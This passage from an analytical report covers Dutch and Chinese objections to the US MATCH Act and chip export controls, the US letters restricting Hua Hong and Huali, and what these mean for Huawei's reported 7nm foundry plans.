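The Dutch government wants the MATCH Act taken out of the defence package. In November its foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that his country "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). He also said he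 would ask other European governments for support. The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, warning that Washington risks undermining the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

The Dutch object mainly to Washington making the decision. The Netherlands itself began limiting exports of some older lithography machines in 2023. But the Dutch also have a lot of money at stake, since China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 and the company expects it to provide about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

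ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that reaches a similar conclusion about US controls in general. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is plausible over a long enough period. Huali's plans for 2027 and 2028, however, depend more on how many machines it can get, and Chinese makers can't yet replace ASML's supply. The MATCH Act would probably leave Huali with a small working line that it could not easily enlarge.

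### China's objections and the Entity List

Beijing has repeatedly objected to US chip controls, but its best-documented statements from 2026 concern measures other than the Hua Hong letters. On 4 June commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian said that American "abuse" of export controls had harmed Chinese companies and destabilised supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). She was answering a question about US efforts to close chip-related loopholes. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, shows that these efforts concerned AI chips and cites lawyers who saw the move as more a clarification than a new restriction. In July Beijing also denounced the plan to add the MATCH Act to the defence bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces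 US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

Neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under US trade sanctions on 29 April, according to FDD, and neither appears to have been added to the Entity List since. The Commerce Department announced additions on 23 November, but *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) identifies them as Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A listing would go further than the letters because it would apply to every exporter of goods under US jurisdiction. It could also hurt Hua Hong's older business, which buys far more equipment than the first 7nm line. Washington may have preferred letters because they target the advanced plants without blocking most American sales to Hua Hong. They also avoided a public listing shortly before President Trump's planned meeting with Xi Jinping in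 May.

It isn't publicly known whether the letters have delayed work at Fab 6 or Fab 8A. If Huali misses its year-end target, the lack of American machines will be an obvious explanation, but low yields or an unfinished process could also be the cause. Reports of Huali replacing American machines with Japanese or Chinese ones would be more direct evidence of the letters' effect.

### What the controls mean for Huawei's motive

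If Huawei wanted a second foundry beyond the reach of US controls, Hua Hong was a poor choice or an unlucky one. The letters went out about five weeks after Reuters revealed the 7nm work, and before anyone had reported a finished chip from the line. Secrecy might not have protected Hua Hong for much longer anyway. FDD cites a report that the Pentagon had considered adding the company to its list of Chinese military companies in November 2025. The MATCH Act would restrict equipment for both SMIC and Hua Hong, which would make Hua Hong even less useful to Huawei as protection against US controls.

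Other reasons for the project still hold. Hua Hong could protect Huawei if SMIC has an accident or allocates wafers to other chip designers instead. The incentive to test Chinese machines grows as foreign ones become harder to buy, and Hua Hong now has more reason to accept losing wafers in those tests.

Huawei may also have expected the restrictions and seen Hua Hong, which could buy American equipment more easily than SMIC, as a way to bring more machines into China first. If so, even a year of easier purchases would have helped, because the machines stay in China after the controls arrive. Nobody has reported that Huawei reasoned this way. The size of any gain would depend on what Fab 6 had received by April 2026, which neither company has disclosed.
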